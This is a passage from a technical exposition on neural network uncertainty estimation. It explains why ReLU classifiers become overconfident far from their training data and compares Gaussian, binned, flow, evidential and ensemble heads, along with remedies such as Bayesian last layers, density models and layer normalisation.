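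$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}}=1$$

To prove it, follow the ray into its final region, where the logit of class $l$ is $\alpha\,v_l\cdot x+a_l$. Let $k$ be the class with the largest slope $v_l\cdot x$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{f_k}$ gives the confidence

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\ne k}\exp\big(\alpha\,(v_l-v_k)\cdot x+a_l-a_k\big)}$$

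Every difference $(v_l-v_k)\cdot x$ is negative, so every exponential shrinks toward zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the constants don't affect the limit. "Almost any" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope.

The small network violates the theorem's condition to the left of zero, where both logits are constant, so its confidence in B stays at 0.73 however far left the input moves. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating the condition unless its output is constant.

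Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant, which only moves the overconfidence farther from the training data. Dividing by 10 lowers the confidence at $x=5$ to 0.71, but the confidence still reaches 0.9999 near $x=47$. Rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, because predictions far from the data have high confidence.

The theorem gives no distance at which the confidence becomes extreme, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. They then trained new networks with a penalty for confident predictions on noise images and on slightly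 altered versions of them. The factor for digits rose to $3\times10^{15}$, and those for CIFAR-10 and house numbers rose to 45.3 and 49.8. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it stayed at 9.9. The penalty did not rule out extreme confidence on any of the four datasets.

Real inputs rarely grow in every coordinate at once, but the theorem also applies when only one grows. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) studies a network that predicts the stage of the disease from a brain scan and a date. The scan stays within its usual range while the date keeps increasing. With the scan held fixed, its contribution to the first layer is constant, so the network behaves like a smaller one whose only input is time, and the theorem applies to it. If a patient's records cover 2005 to 2008, a prediction for 2025 may put nearly all the probability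 on one stage just because 17 years have passed.

### The other heads along the same ray

A point head returns one of these straight lines, so its prediction rises or falls without limit unless the final slope is exactly zero. Suppose the learned line starts at 300,000 dollars for a new house and falls by 2,000 dollars per year of age. The prediction for a 200-year-old house is then −100,000 dollars. The average of the correct prices is never negative, but the training data don't determine that average at ages they don't cover.

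Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to compute $x^2$ from examples between −3 and 3. A ReLU network that leaves this range with a slope of 6 continues as $6x-9$, which gives 171 at $x=30$, where the right answer is 900. The researchers also tested GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in transformers. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but fitting the curve usually takes units facing both ways, and 14 of 15 trained GELU networks grew without limit on both sides. In the remaining network every unit faced the same way, so its prediction levelled off on the left.

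Sigmoid units, which flatten on both sides, gave predictions that levelled off near 20 and 23. So with the same kind of point head, the activation function determined whether predictions grew without limit. Extrapolating in a straight line can also be exactly right. A ReLU network trained on $|x|$, with the corner inside its training range, has almost no error outside that range.

A Gaussian head often outputs the logarithm of its variance, which keeps the variance positive. Far from the data, this logarithm also follows a straight line. The sign of its slope may come from a trend in the noise near the edge of the data, or from chance, and nothing in the head makes the variance grow with distance from the data. If the slope is −0.5, the variance shrinks by a factor of $e^5$, about 150, over ten units. If the slope is +0.5, the variance grows by the same factor. Suppose the standard deviation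 is 1 at the edge of the data and the mean drifts from the true value by 0.1 per unit. After ten units the mean is wrong by 1, which is 12 standard deviations in the first case and less than a tenth of one in the second.

A mixture head computes its weights with a softmax, so the theorem applies to them as well. Far from the data, one curve usually gets all the weight, even if the head learned two modes correctly within the data. The prediction is then a single bell curve whose mean and width follow straight lines, like those of a Gaussian head.

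A binned head can't predict a value outside its range, so its error has a limit. But far from the training data, it usually puts nearly all its probability on the bin whose logit rises fastest, which may be anywhere in the range. It might therefore give a castle among suburban houses a probability close to 1 of having an ordinary suburban price. How quickly the probability concentrates depends on the difference in slope between the two fastest-rising logits. If the slopes differ by 1 per unit of distance, the second bin's probability falls from equal to the first's to a thousandth of it within about 7 units. If they differ by 0.01, this takes about 690 units.

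### Flow heads and invalid inputs

If the features of the input grow along a ray and nothing normalises them, a ReLU flow head's velocity at any fixed point and time also eventually changes linearly. In *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026) argue that there is a danger much closer to the data, where a smooth flow model turns an invalid input into a plausible output without any sign that the input is invalid.

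Their argument compares an invalid input with a valid one nearby. Let $u$ be the straight velocity from the noise to an answer, and let the excess be the average squared difference between the learned velocity and $u$. If the learned velocity is never larger than $M$, and changes by at most $K$ per unit of change in the input, then the excess changes by at most

$$2K\,(M+\|u\|)$$

per unit. With $K=0.1$ and both speeds equal to 2, moving the input by 0.1 changes the excess by at most 0.08. The path for the invalid input is then almost as direct as the path for the valid one, so its shape gives no warning. Tsakonas and colleagues expect $K$ to be small because networks tend to learn smooth functions. That is an observed tendency that the proof takes as given, and the bound becomes too loose to be useful as the distance grows.

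They tested the idea by scoring how far each path strayed from a straight line. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random invalid input scores higher than a random valid one, so 0.5 is chance. In one test, valid inputs were points on a spiral and the model had to generate other points on it. The AUROC was 0.495. This is unsurprising, because the correct distribution of outputs was the same for every valid input, so the model could ignore its input. A second test is more informative, because the model needed its input to predict the next ten positions along the spiral. The AUROC was still only 0.594.

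One weather test used temperature maps with physically impossible hot spots added to cold areas. The shape of a single model's paths again gave a weak warning signal, scoring 0.599, but disagreement among three separately trained flow models gave a stronger one, scoring 0.863.

Their remedy changes the training but not the form of the head. It creates invalid inputs by slightly altering valid ones in the directions that most disturb the flow, and penalises the model unless the velocities at these invalid inputs differ from the straight path by a set margin. This raised the weather score to 0.991, while the forecasting error rose only from 0.00081 to 0.00082.

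### Remedies that change the head

Ordinary training settles on a single value for each weight, although the data are usually compatible with a range of values. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the weights of the last layer with a joint bell curve centred on the trained values. The Laplace approximation sets its spread from the curvature of the loss: if changing a weight hardly worsens the fit, that weight gets a wide spread. For two classes, averaging the predictions over all these weights is roughly the same as replacing the logit with

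$$z(x)=\frac{\mu^\top\phi(x)}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)}}$$

where $\mu$ holds the trained weights and $\Sigma$ their variances and covariances. When the features grow, the top and the bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate, so $z$ approaches a limit and the confidence stays below 1. Because the bottom is always positive, the preferred class doesn't change and accuracy is unaffected. The method also works on a network that has already been trained. The proof covers only two classes, although Kristiadi and colleagues found similar benefits with more classes in experiments.

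Another approach adds a class for unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary extra class is not guaranteed to work, because its logit also becomes linear far from the training data, and another class's logit may rise faster. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compute the extra logit from the squares of the features, with positive weights. If the features grow, their squares eventually outgrow any weighted sum of the features, so the extra class gets the highest probability.

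A third approach estimates directly how familiar the input is. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, fit one density $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ to the training inputs and another, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$, to a broad collection of unrelated images. Both are sums of bell curves. The final probability of class $y$ among $M$ classes is

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,q(y\mid x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)/M}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

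where $q$ is the ordinary softmax and the two densities have equal prior weight. If every curve in $p_{\text{out}}$ is wider than every curve in $p_{\text{in}}$, then $p_{\text{in}}$ falls to zero faster, and all classes approach a probability of $1/M$. Meinke and Hein also give an explicit distance beyond which this is true to any chosen accuracy.

The table shows the results of each method for the network with a logit difference of $2x-1$. In the Bayesian rows, the weight of 2 has a variance of 1 or 16, and the constant is treated as known. The extra class has a logit of $0.1x^2-3$, and B has a logit of 0. The two densities are bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 3.

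| Method | Probability of A at $x=1$ | at $x=5$ | at $x=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.73 | 0.9999 | 1.00 |
| Bayesian last layer, variance 1 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Bayesian last layer, variance 16 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Extra class with squared features | 0.72 | 0.9998 | 0.00 |
| Density model | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Confidence can approach a limit that is below 1 but still high, such as 0.96. A larger variance lowers this limit, but it also lowers confidence at $x=1$, where the network has data. Kristiadi and colleagues warn of this trade-off. The extra class makes almost no difference at $x=5$ and overtakes A only near $x=21$. Rashid and colleagues therefore train the extra class on a separate set of unfamiliar images, so that it also responds to inputs nearer the data.

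Hoffmann and Klein apply the Bayesian last layer to their Alzheimer's network. They trained the network on records from 2005 to 2008 and tested it on the same patients' later scans, from 2016 to 2025. The Bayesian version did substantially better on these long-term predictions than the version with fixed weights. But the later test sets were small, with 92 and 11 observations, and choosing the variance required a few examples from outside the training period.

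Sums of bell curves describe photographs only crudely. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, point out that such a density gives no useful guarantee for unfamiliar images close to the training data. They replace it with a small second network that estimates the probability that an input is familiar. All the weights in its last layer are negative, and ReLU units never output negative numbers. If the output of any unit feeding that layer keeps growing along the ray, the estimate therefore falls to zero and the classifier's confidence falls to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. This condition held in every case they checked. On CIFAR-10 the combined system was 94.99% accurate, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary classifier.

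Regression heads can also use a density, if it describes the features instead of the raw input. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a model of how single cells respond, relies on a theorem about an earlier model, NatPN. As an input moves outward, its ReLU features also move outward, and both the density at those features and the evidence behind the prediction fall to zero. The theorem requires the rows of the feature map's weights to be independent in each region. This ensures that the features keep moving, because the density would stop falling if every feature stopped changing.

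### Remedies that change the body

Radial basis function networks replace the straight lines altogether. Each training example $x_l$ contributes a bump that fades with distance, and the logit of class $k$ is a weighted sum of the bumps:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}$$

Far from every example all the logits are close to zero, so the softmax divides the probability almost equally. Hein and colleagues prove that every class probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

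$$r^2\ge\frac1\gamma\ln\frac{A}{\ln(1+K\epsilon)}$$

Here $A$ is the largest total difference between the bump weights of two classes. For two classes with $\gamma=1$ and $A=10$, a distance of 2.5 is enough to bring both probabilities within 0.01 of one half. The guarantee depends on a useful measure of distance, but Meinke and Hein note that ordinary distance between pixel values is a relatively bad one for images. Hein and colleagues call a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem, and Meinke and Hein's density model was a first answer to it.

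Layer normalisation is a smaller change, and many networks already include it. For each input, it subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. The values 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 10, 20 and 30. Once the input is large, moving ten times as far along a ray therefore makes little difference to the later layers. Rashid and colleagues observe that the logits then remain bounded, so the confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalisation doesn't ensure this, because it uses averages from the training data, so an unfamiliar input can still produce very large values.

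A bounded logit can still be large. If a layer of 128 units is normalised just before the head, and the difference between two classes' weight vectors has length 1, the classes' logits can differ by up to 11.3, which is enough for a confidence of 0.99999.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a stronger result for point heads. They consider infinitely wide networks trained to convergence by gradient descent on squared error. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the average prediction over random starting weights grow without limit. Applying layer normalisation just once, anywhere in the network, keeps that average within a finite bound at every input for any finite training set, though the bound depends on the training data. No such bound covers all the weight settings that minimise the training loss, so the guarantee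 depends on which of them training reaches.

Their experiments with networks of ordinary width agree with the theory. Networks with two layers of 128 units extrapolated in straight lines without normalisation and levelled off with it. They also trained networks on real data from proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and predicted a structural measure for larger ones. The share of variation explained, $R^2$, was 0.50 with normalisation and 0.31 without, although the two scores were almost equal on smaller proteins. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, scored 0.27. Its predictions also level off outside the data, so boundedness alone can't explain the improvement. Ziomek and colleagues add that levelling off is wrong when a trend continues beyond the data.

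### Bounded inputs and gaps inside the data

The theorem of Hein and colleagues applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. A date or a floor area can, for practical purposes, but a pixel's brightness usually lies between 0 and 1. Most of the scaled noise images in their experiment were therefore not valid images. When they clipped these images to the permitted range, each of the four ordinary networks still had a confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of them. So networks can also be confident about valid images that are meaningless. The experiment doesn't show how common such images are, because it scaled the noise until the networks were confident. Real classifiers often lose confidence on unfamiliar photographs.

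The argument about rays also doesn't cover gaps between training examples. Suppose the examples lie between 0 and 1 and between 9 and 10. If both groups belong to class A, a ReLU network may be just as confident in A at $x=5$ as it is within either group. If the lower group belongs to A and the upper group to B, the confidence must fall to one half somewhere in between, but the data don't determine where. A network could switch classes at $x=2$ and be almost certain of B at $x=5$.

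The guarantees for the Bayesian last layer and for the extra class with squared features describe the limit along a ray, so they don't determine the prediction at $x=5$. The guarantees for radial basis functions and for Meinke and Hein's density model depend on the distance to the nearest training example, so they also apply inside a wide enough gap. With the radial basis settings above, any point in the middle of a gap more than 5 units wide gets nearly equal probabilities for both classes.

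## Controlled regression experiments with Gaussian, evidential and binned heads

Each head's ideal predictions are the ones it would make if training reached the lowest possible loss. Researchers can check whether training does so with small regression experiments in which they know the true curve behind the data. With a Gaussian head, it sometimes doesn't, and training neglects the examples the network fits worst, which may be the only examples in a sparse input region.

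### A sine curve that a Gaussian head failed to learn

In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the curve $y=0.4\sin(2\pi x)$ with added noise of standard deviation 0.01. With squared error, the network reached the best possible fit after about 100,000 updates. With a Gaussian head and the usual likelihood loss, its fit was still poor after 10 million updates. It fitted part of the curve closely but the rest only crudely, and predicted a wide band there. Changing the optimiser, the settings or the architecture did not remove the problem.

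The true mean minimises the Gaussian loss, so the lowest point of the loss is in the right place. What goes wrong is the route to it. For one example, the derivative of the Gaussian loss $\ell$ with respect to the predicted mean is

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\mu}=\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2}$$

The derivative of the Gaussian loss with respect to the mean is $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$, which is the derivative of half the squared error, $\mu-y$, weighted by $1/\sigma^2$. The network outputs $\sigma$, so it sets the weight of each example.

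Early in training, the network can fit little more than a straight line to the wave, and the predicted width grows to match the errors. Errors above and below the line balance, so the line stays straight. Eventually the randomness of training upsets this balance somewhere, and the fit improves there. The width then shrinks, which gives those examples more weight and improves the fit further.

Suppose the typical error and the predicted width are both 0.01 where the network has learned the wave, and both 0.28, the wave's typical height, elsewhere. The gradient on the mean then has a size of $0.01/0.01^2=100$ for a well-fitted example and $0.28/0.28^2\approx3.6$ for a badly fitted one. Under squared error, the sizes would be 0.01 and 0.28, so the badly fitted example would dominate. Seitzer and colleagues describe the effect as a change in how often training samples each example. For points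 in the badly fitted region, the equivalent sampling probability fell from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

Scarcity makes this worse. With the same widths, a badly fitted example has 1/784 of the weight of a well-fitted one. If a sparse region contains 1% of the data and the network hasn't fitted it yet, the region gets about 1/78,000 of the total weight.

The weighting is useful when some measurements really are noisier than others, because a good estimate of the mean should rely less on the noisy ones. But the loss does not distinguish noisy examples from ones that the network has not yet learned to predict. In a simulated task where a network had to predict how an object slides, the Gaussian head gave high variances to a fraction of the examples, so they had almost no effect on training. Seitzer and colleagues found that these were the most important examples, because they contained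 the physical interactions that the network was supposed to learn.

### Two corrections

Their remedy, called β-NLL, multiplies the loss of each example by $\sigma^{2\beta}$. The program treats this factor as a constant when it computes derivatives, so the network can't lower its loss by changing the factor itself. The derivative for the mean becomes

$$\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}$$

Setting $\beta=0$ gives the ordinary Gaussian loss, and $\beta=1$ gives the derivative of squared error. At $\beta=0.5$, the denominator is $\sigma$, so both points in the example above pull with strength 1. This setting generally gave the best compromise between an accurate mean and a good likelihood, and it fitted the sine curve without difficulty.

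On the sliding task, $\beta=0.5$ reduced the typical error from 0.0192 to 0.0064, compared with 0.0068 for plain squared error. On a harder task with a simulated robot arm, it reduced the error from 0.00163 to 0.00096. The results were less consistent on twelve small datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection. The error fell from 2.25 to 1.12 on a dataset about the energy use of buildings, but rose from 1.22 to 2.35 on one about the resistance of yachts, with large differences between runs. Squared error was the best method, or statistically tied with the best, on all twelve datasets. These results give little reason to add a width if only the mean matters.

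A Student's t head, which outputs a distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian, had the best or tied-for-best likelihood on ten of the twelve datasets, compared with five for $\beta=0.5$. Seitzer and colleagues suspect that such heads do well because they allow for error in the variance. Their main comparisons used test examples from the same sources as the training data, so the results show little about unfamiliar inputs.

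Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, set the stricter requirement that adding a variance output to a network should never make its mean less accurate. To meet it, they remove the factor of $1/\sigma^2$ from the derivative for the mean and stop the derivative for the variance from reaching the layers that the two outputs share.

With both changes, every update to the shared layers and the mean output is identical to the update under squared error. A network trained this way therefore learns the same mean as one trained with squared error, provided both start from the same weights and see the same examples in the same order. The variance output learns from the resulting features.

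Unlike most work on this problem, their experiments test sparse inputs directly. They drew nearly all of 500 training points between $x=2.5$ and $x=7.5$ from the curve $y=x\sin x$ with added noise, and placed one isolated point at 0.5 and another at 9.5. A network trained with squared error fitted the dense region and passed through both isolated points. The ordinary Gaussian head fitted the dense region quickly but missed badly at 9.5, and raised its variance there until the point had almost no influence. Using $\beta=0.5$ only reduced the problem. With $\beta=1$ or the method of Stirn and colleagues, the mean reached both points.

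Passing through the isolated points was correct here because they lay exactly on the true curve. In real data, an isolated point might be a recording error, and a network that fits it would then be wrong throughout the surrounding region. No weighting rule can distinguish a valid measurement from an error using that one point alone.

The method matched the mean-only network on all eleven UCI datasets, as the proof guarantees. On the yacht data, rescaled to unit variance, the ordinary Gaussian head had a typical error of 0.657 and the new method had 0.0226. However, an accurate mean did not guarantee a reliable width. On the Boston house prices, the new method's average log-likelihood was −17.4, far below the ordinary Gaussian head's −2.04, so some of its predicted widths must have been much too small. The method also can't achieve a lower squared error than the mean-only network, which other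 weightings sometimes do. On one dataset measuring how strongly Cas13, a protein that destroys chosen RNA molecules, suppresses a gene's activity, $\beta=0.5$ had an error of 0.272, compared with 0.279 for the mean-only network.

### Does the failure occur in large networks?

In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained modern networks on molecules, faces, house prices and songs. They found that networks with Gaussian heads mostly predicted means about as accurately as networks trained with squared error. For one electronic property of molecules, the ordinary Gaussian head had the lower average error, 25.4 against 26.6. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers often stopped training when the validation likelihood was best, which can be before the mean has converged.

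Early stopping can't explain the result on the sine curve, because training there ran a hundred times longer than was necessary with squared error. Network size may explain more of the difference. In the sine experiment, larger networks and larger learning rates tended to give better fits, and Jordahn and colleagues' networks were large enough to fit their training data closely. A large network can presumably fit the data almost anywhere before the widths in the easy regions have shrunk much.

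Large networks have the opposite trouble with their widths. The derivative of the loss with respect to the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}$$

Once the network fits a training point exactly, the derivative of the Gaussian loss with respect to the variance is $1/(2\sigma^2)$. This is always positive, so training keeps reducing the variance, and does so faster as the variance gets smaller. Reducing $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers the loss on that point by 4.6, and the loss can keep falling without limit. Jordahn and colleagues found that predicted variances shrank to almost zero and gave extremely poor likelihoods on new data. The variances were still mostly larger where the errors were larger, and multiplying them all by one constant, chosen on held-out data, was enough to correct their scale.

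Penalties on large weights are the traditional way to prevent overfitting. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) proves that without any penalty the Gaussian loss has no finite minimum in a sufficiently flexible network, and that penalising only the mean or only the variance doesn't fix this. If only the variance has to be smooth, the mean can pass through every training point and the variance can shrink everywhere at once. If only the mean has to be smooth, its curve will usually still pass exactly through some training point, where the variance can shrink to zero.

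With both penalties, the network's predictions depend heavily on the balance between them. At one extreme, the network fits every target exactly and predicts no noise, while at the other it predicts a constant and treats all the variation as noise. Wong-Toi and colleagues found sharp transitions between these extremes, a fairly narrow stable range, and large differences between repeated runs. Two analysts who choose slightly different penalties could therefore get very different error bars from the same data and head.

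Jordahn and colleagues avoid the choice by training the mean first and freezing it. They then fit small linear variance heads on held-out examples, using features from several layers. For one of the predicted energies, variance heads fitted on as few as 200 held-out molecules, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, beat Gaussian heads trained in the usual way.

### What the width measures away from the data

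A network's predicted variance includes both noise in the targets and error in the predicted mean. Stirn and colleagues separated the two using a network that compressed and rebuilt images of handwritten digits. On images without noise, the predicted variance was largest around the edges of the strokes, where compression loses detail. They then added noise of known size to a patch of each image and trained a second network. Subtracting the first network's variances from the second's accurately recovered the size of the added noise. The method needs a clean copy of the data, which scientists can sometimes approximate by averaging repeated measurements.

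Neither part has to grow in a region without data. Jordahn and colleagues point out that smoothness keeps a classifier uncertain near the boundary between two classes, but doesn't ensure that a Gaussian head is uncertain between clusters of data. If a classifier's score for one class over the other changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then the score is at most $Lr$ at a distance $r$ from the boundary. With $L=2$ and $r=0.5$, the confidence can't exceed 0.73. A Gaussian head's mean and standard deviation aren't linked in this way. The mean can move smoothly from 2 in one cluster to 8 in another while the standard deviation stays at 0.1 across the gap.

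One experiment tested whether predicted variances are higher on unfamiliar inputs. It trained networks on QM9, a collection of small molecules, then compared their variances for new QM9 molecules with those for molecules from another collection, Alchemy. The AUROC of ordinary Gaussian heads ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 across ten chemical properties, where 0.5 is chance. The variances therefore contained information about unfamiliarity, even though the loss had no term for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Some of that information may only reflect molecule size, because the network adds up one variance contribution per atom, and larger molecules tend to get larger sums.

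Better predicted widths on familiar molecules did not ensure better detection of unfamiliar ones. For the energy $U_0$, the variance heads fitted afterwards had a better negative log-likelihood on QM9 than the ordinary Gaussian head (−3.46 against −2.93) but a worse AUROC (0.71 against 0.91). Across the ten properties, each method was ahead on five. The method of Stirn and colleagues scored 0.40 on one property, which is below chance, though with a standard error of 0.14. A possible reason is that a network trained only to predict the mean can discard information irrelevant to the mean before it reaches the variance head.

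Ranking inputs correctly is also easier than giving them wide enough error bars. Chen and Ferson (2026), in *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data*, sorted the examples in eight UCI datasets by distance from the centre of the data, trained on one part and tested both inside and outside it. They measured coverage, the share of true answers that fall within the predicted range. The table gives results for training on half of the available training data. The last column gives the width of their own method's predictions outside the training range, as a multiple of the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the answers.

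| Dataset | Gaussian head, inside | Gaussian head, outside | Width of Chen and Ferson's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 1.00 | 0.73 | 75 |
| Naval propulsion | 1.00 | 0.50 | 242 |
| Robot arm | 0.97 | 0.86 | 4.4 |
| Yacht | 0.69 | 0.46 | 1.2 |
| Boston | 0.26 | 0.15 | 2.3 |

Coverage was lower outside the training range than inside it on all eight datasets. On the Boston prices, the Gaussian head's intervals were too narrow even inside the range, where they missed three quarters of the true prices. Chen and Ferson attribute the low coverage to the lack of any model of epistemic uncertainty. Their own method widens its intervals with distance from the training data, and it covered every true value on every dataset. For naval propulsion, though, its intervals were 242 times as wide as the range containing nearly all the true values. That is too wide to be useful, so coverage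 has to be judged together with interval width.

Another common remedy, conformal prediction, widens a model's error bars until they cover a chosen share of held-out examples. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that the shape of the error bars depends on the network and the held-out examples, and that the method doesn't determine how the network should behave beyond its training range.

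### Ensembles of Gaussian heads

Several networks trained from different random starting weights usually agree where data are plentiful and may disagree where there are none. A deep ensemble uses this disagreement. It gives each of $M$ networks a Gaussian head and averages their bell curves with equal weights. To find the variance of the average, take the mean of $y^2$, which is $\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2$ for each member, and subtract the square of the overall mean $\bar\mu$. The result has two parts:

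$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_i\sigma_i^2}_{\text{average variance}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement of the means}}$$

Suppose three networks value an ordinary house at 298,000, 300,000 and 302,000 dollars, each with a standard deviation of 20,000. Their disagreement adds almost nothing, so the combined standard deviation is still about 20,000. For a castle, they predict 250,000, 400,000 and 850,000 dollars. Although each standard deviation is still 20,000, the combined one is about 256,000, and 99% of the variance comes from disagreement. Analysts usually interpret the average of the networks' variances as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

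In *Probabilistic Regression via Neural Network Ensembles*, Winheim, Amirkhanian and colleagues trained networks on a noisy sine curve with the data between $x=0.25$ and $x=0.75$ removed. An ensemble of five small networks with Gaussian heads became clearly less certain inside the gap. So did their own ensemble, whose members each output a single number and train together to match the overall pattern of the data. LipNet, a single network that outputs five possible answers at once, did not become clearly less certain there, although it had about the same number of weights and predicted just as well where there were data. Its five answers share all their earlier layers, which may make them differ less where there are no data.

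Ensembling doesn't fix an output head that can't represent the distribution of answers. Each Gaussian head has the same ideal mean, so when two answers are equally common, all the members predict their average. Winheim and colleagues left the deep ensemble out of their test with two modes for this reason. They show the same averaging in a Bayesian network with a Gaussian likelihood, even though that network keeps a distribution over its weights. In their own ensemble, different members learned different modes. The members' disagreement then reflects both real variation in the answer and lack of data, and the two can't be separated afterwards.

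Disagreement between ensemble members does not always increase with distance from the training data. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, trained ensembles of 100 networks on 90% of a set of 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms. They compared four ways of making the networks differ, including different starting weights and different samples of the data. The networks had point heads, so disagreement was the only measure of uncertainty. For properties that depend on unfamiliar arrangements, such as the energy of a crystal as it is stretched or squeezed, the disagreement often levelled off or shrank while the errors grew.

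This may be partly because the networks used the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens on both sides. If the inputs to its units keep growing, each member's output levels off and the members stop moving apart. Members can also agree on the wrong mean at an isolated point if they all fail to fit it. Stirn and colleagues doubted that averaging would fix the faults of the underlying Gaussian head, and they report large gains from applying their correction to each member.

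### Evidential heads

An ensemble of five costs five times as much to run as one network. In 2020, Amini and colleagues proposed a head that aims to give both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. Instead of one mean and one variance, the evidential head outputs a distribution over possible means and variances. It has four outputs. The value $m$ is the best guess for the mean, $\nu$ acts like the number of observations behind that guess, and $a$ and $b$ describe the variance. The two uncertainties are then

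$$\text{aleatoric}=\frac{b}{a-1},\qquad\text{epistemic}=\frac{b}{\nu(a-1)}$$

If $\nu$ is large, the head treats the mean as well supported and the epistemic part is small. To train the head, one averages over all the possible means and variances. This gives a Student's t distribution for the answer, with $2a$ degrees of freedom, a setting that controls the tails, and a squared scale of

$$\frac{b(1+\nu)}{\nu a}$$

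The loss is the negative log-likelihood of this distribution plus a penalty proportional to $|y-m|\,(2\nu+a)$, which discourages high evidence where the prediction misses.

Meinert and colleagues objected that the likelihood can't determine all four outputs. With $a=2$, $\nu=1$ and $b=1$, the squared scale is 1, and the aleatoric and epistemic parts are both 1. If $\nu=0.25$ and $b=0.4$ instead, the squared scale is still 1, but the aleatoric part is 0.4 and the epistemic part is 1.6. Both settings predict the same distribution of answers, so only the penalty can distinguish them, however much data there is. The penalty lowers $\nu$ where errors are large, which can happen because the answers are noisy, even in a region with a million examples. Where there are no training examples, neither the likelihood nor the penalty applies, and $\nu$ depends on how the network's layers extrapolate.

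A related objection applies to evidential losses that average an ordinary loss over the candidate distributions. Suppose seven of ten observations belong to class A. The average cross-entropy is 0.69 for a candidate that gives A a probability of 0.5, 0.61 for one that gives it 0.7, and 0.76 for one that gives it 0.9. Spreading the weight evenly over the three candidates gives a loss of 0.69, while putting all the weight on 0.7 gives the lowest loss, 0.61. These figures would be the same for seven million observations out of ten million, so the loss is lowest at complete certainty about the probability in both cases. Bengs and colleagues concluded that minimising such a loss does not produce a faithful measure of epistemic uncertainty.

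*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) applies an evidential method to clicks on ranked results. It accepts a proof of this kind and acknowledges that its own training would in theory collapse to a single point, but keeps the method as a heuristic. An extra term in the loss favours spreading probability over several explanations that fit about equally well, and stopping the training early prevents the collapse. This is reasonable if the user only needs a rough warning signal. But the spread depends on the strength of the extra term and on when training stops, so it can't serve as a measured probability of error.

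Shen and colleagues argued in 2024 that evidential uncertainty need not disappear even with unlimited data. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem in an experiment on CIFAR-100, where an evidential classifier's epistemic uncertainty sometimes rose as the training set grew, although more data should reduce it. In the same test, uncertainty fell steadily for the competing method that the paper proposes.

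Evidential classifiers also have a training problem that resembles the one in Gaussian heads. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that if the network assigns no evidence to an example, the derivative of the loss vanishes there, so the network learns nothing from the examples it is most uncertain about. In a Gaussian head, the learning signal only becomes weak.

### Binned heads against squared error

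A binned head avoids the $1/\sigma^2$ weighting because it has no separate width. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the score of bin $i$ is $h_i-c_i$, the predicted probability minus the target probability. The absolute values of these differences sum to at most 2, however far the prediction is from the answer. Under squared error, a miss of 100 gives a derivative 100 times as large as a miss of 1.

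In *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression*, Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024) asked why binned heads often predict better than point heads, even when the user wants only the mean. Their histogram loss spreads each training target over neighbouring bins as a narrow bell curve, and the mean of the network's output histogram is the prediction. If the bins extend far enough past the data, rounding to bins shifts the ideal mean by at most half a bin width.

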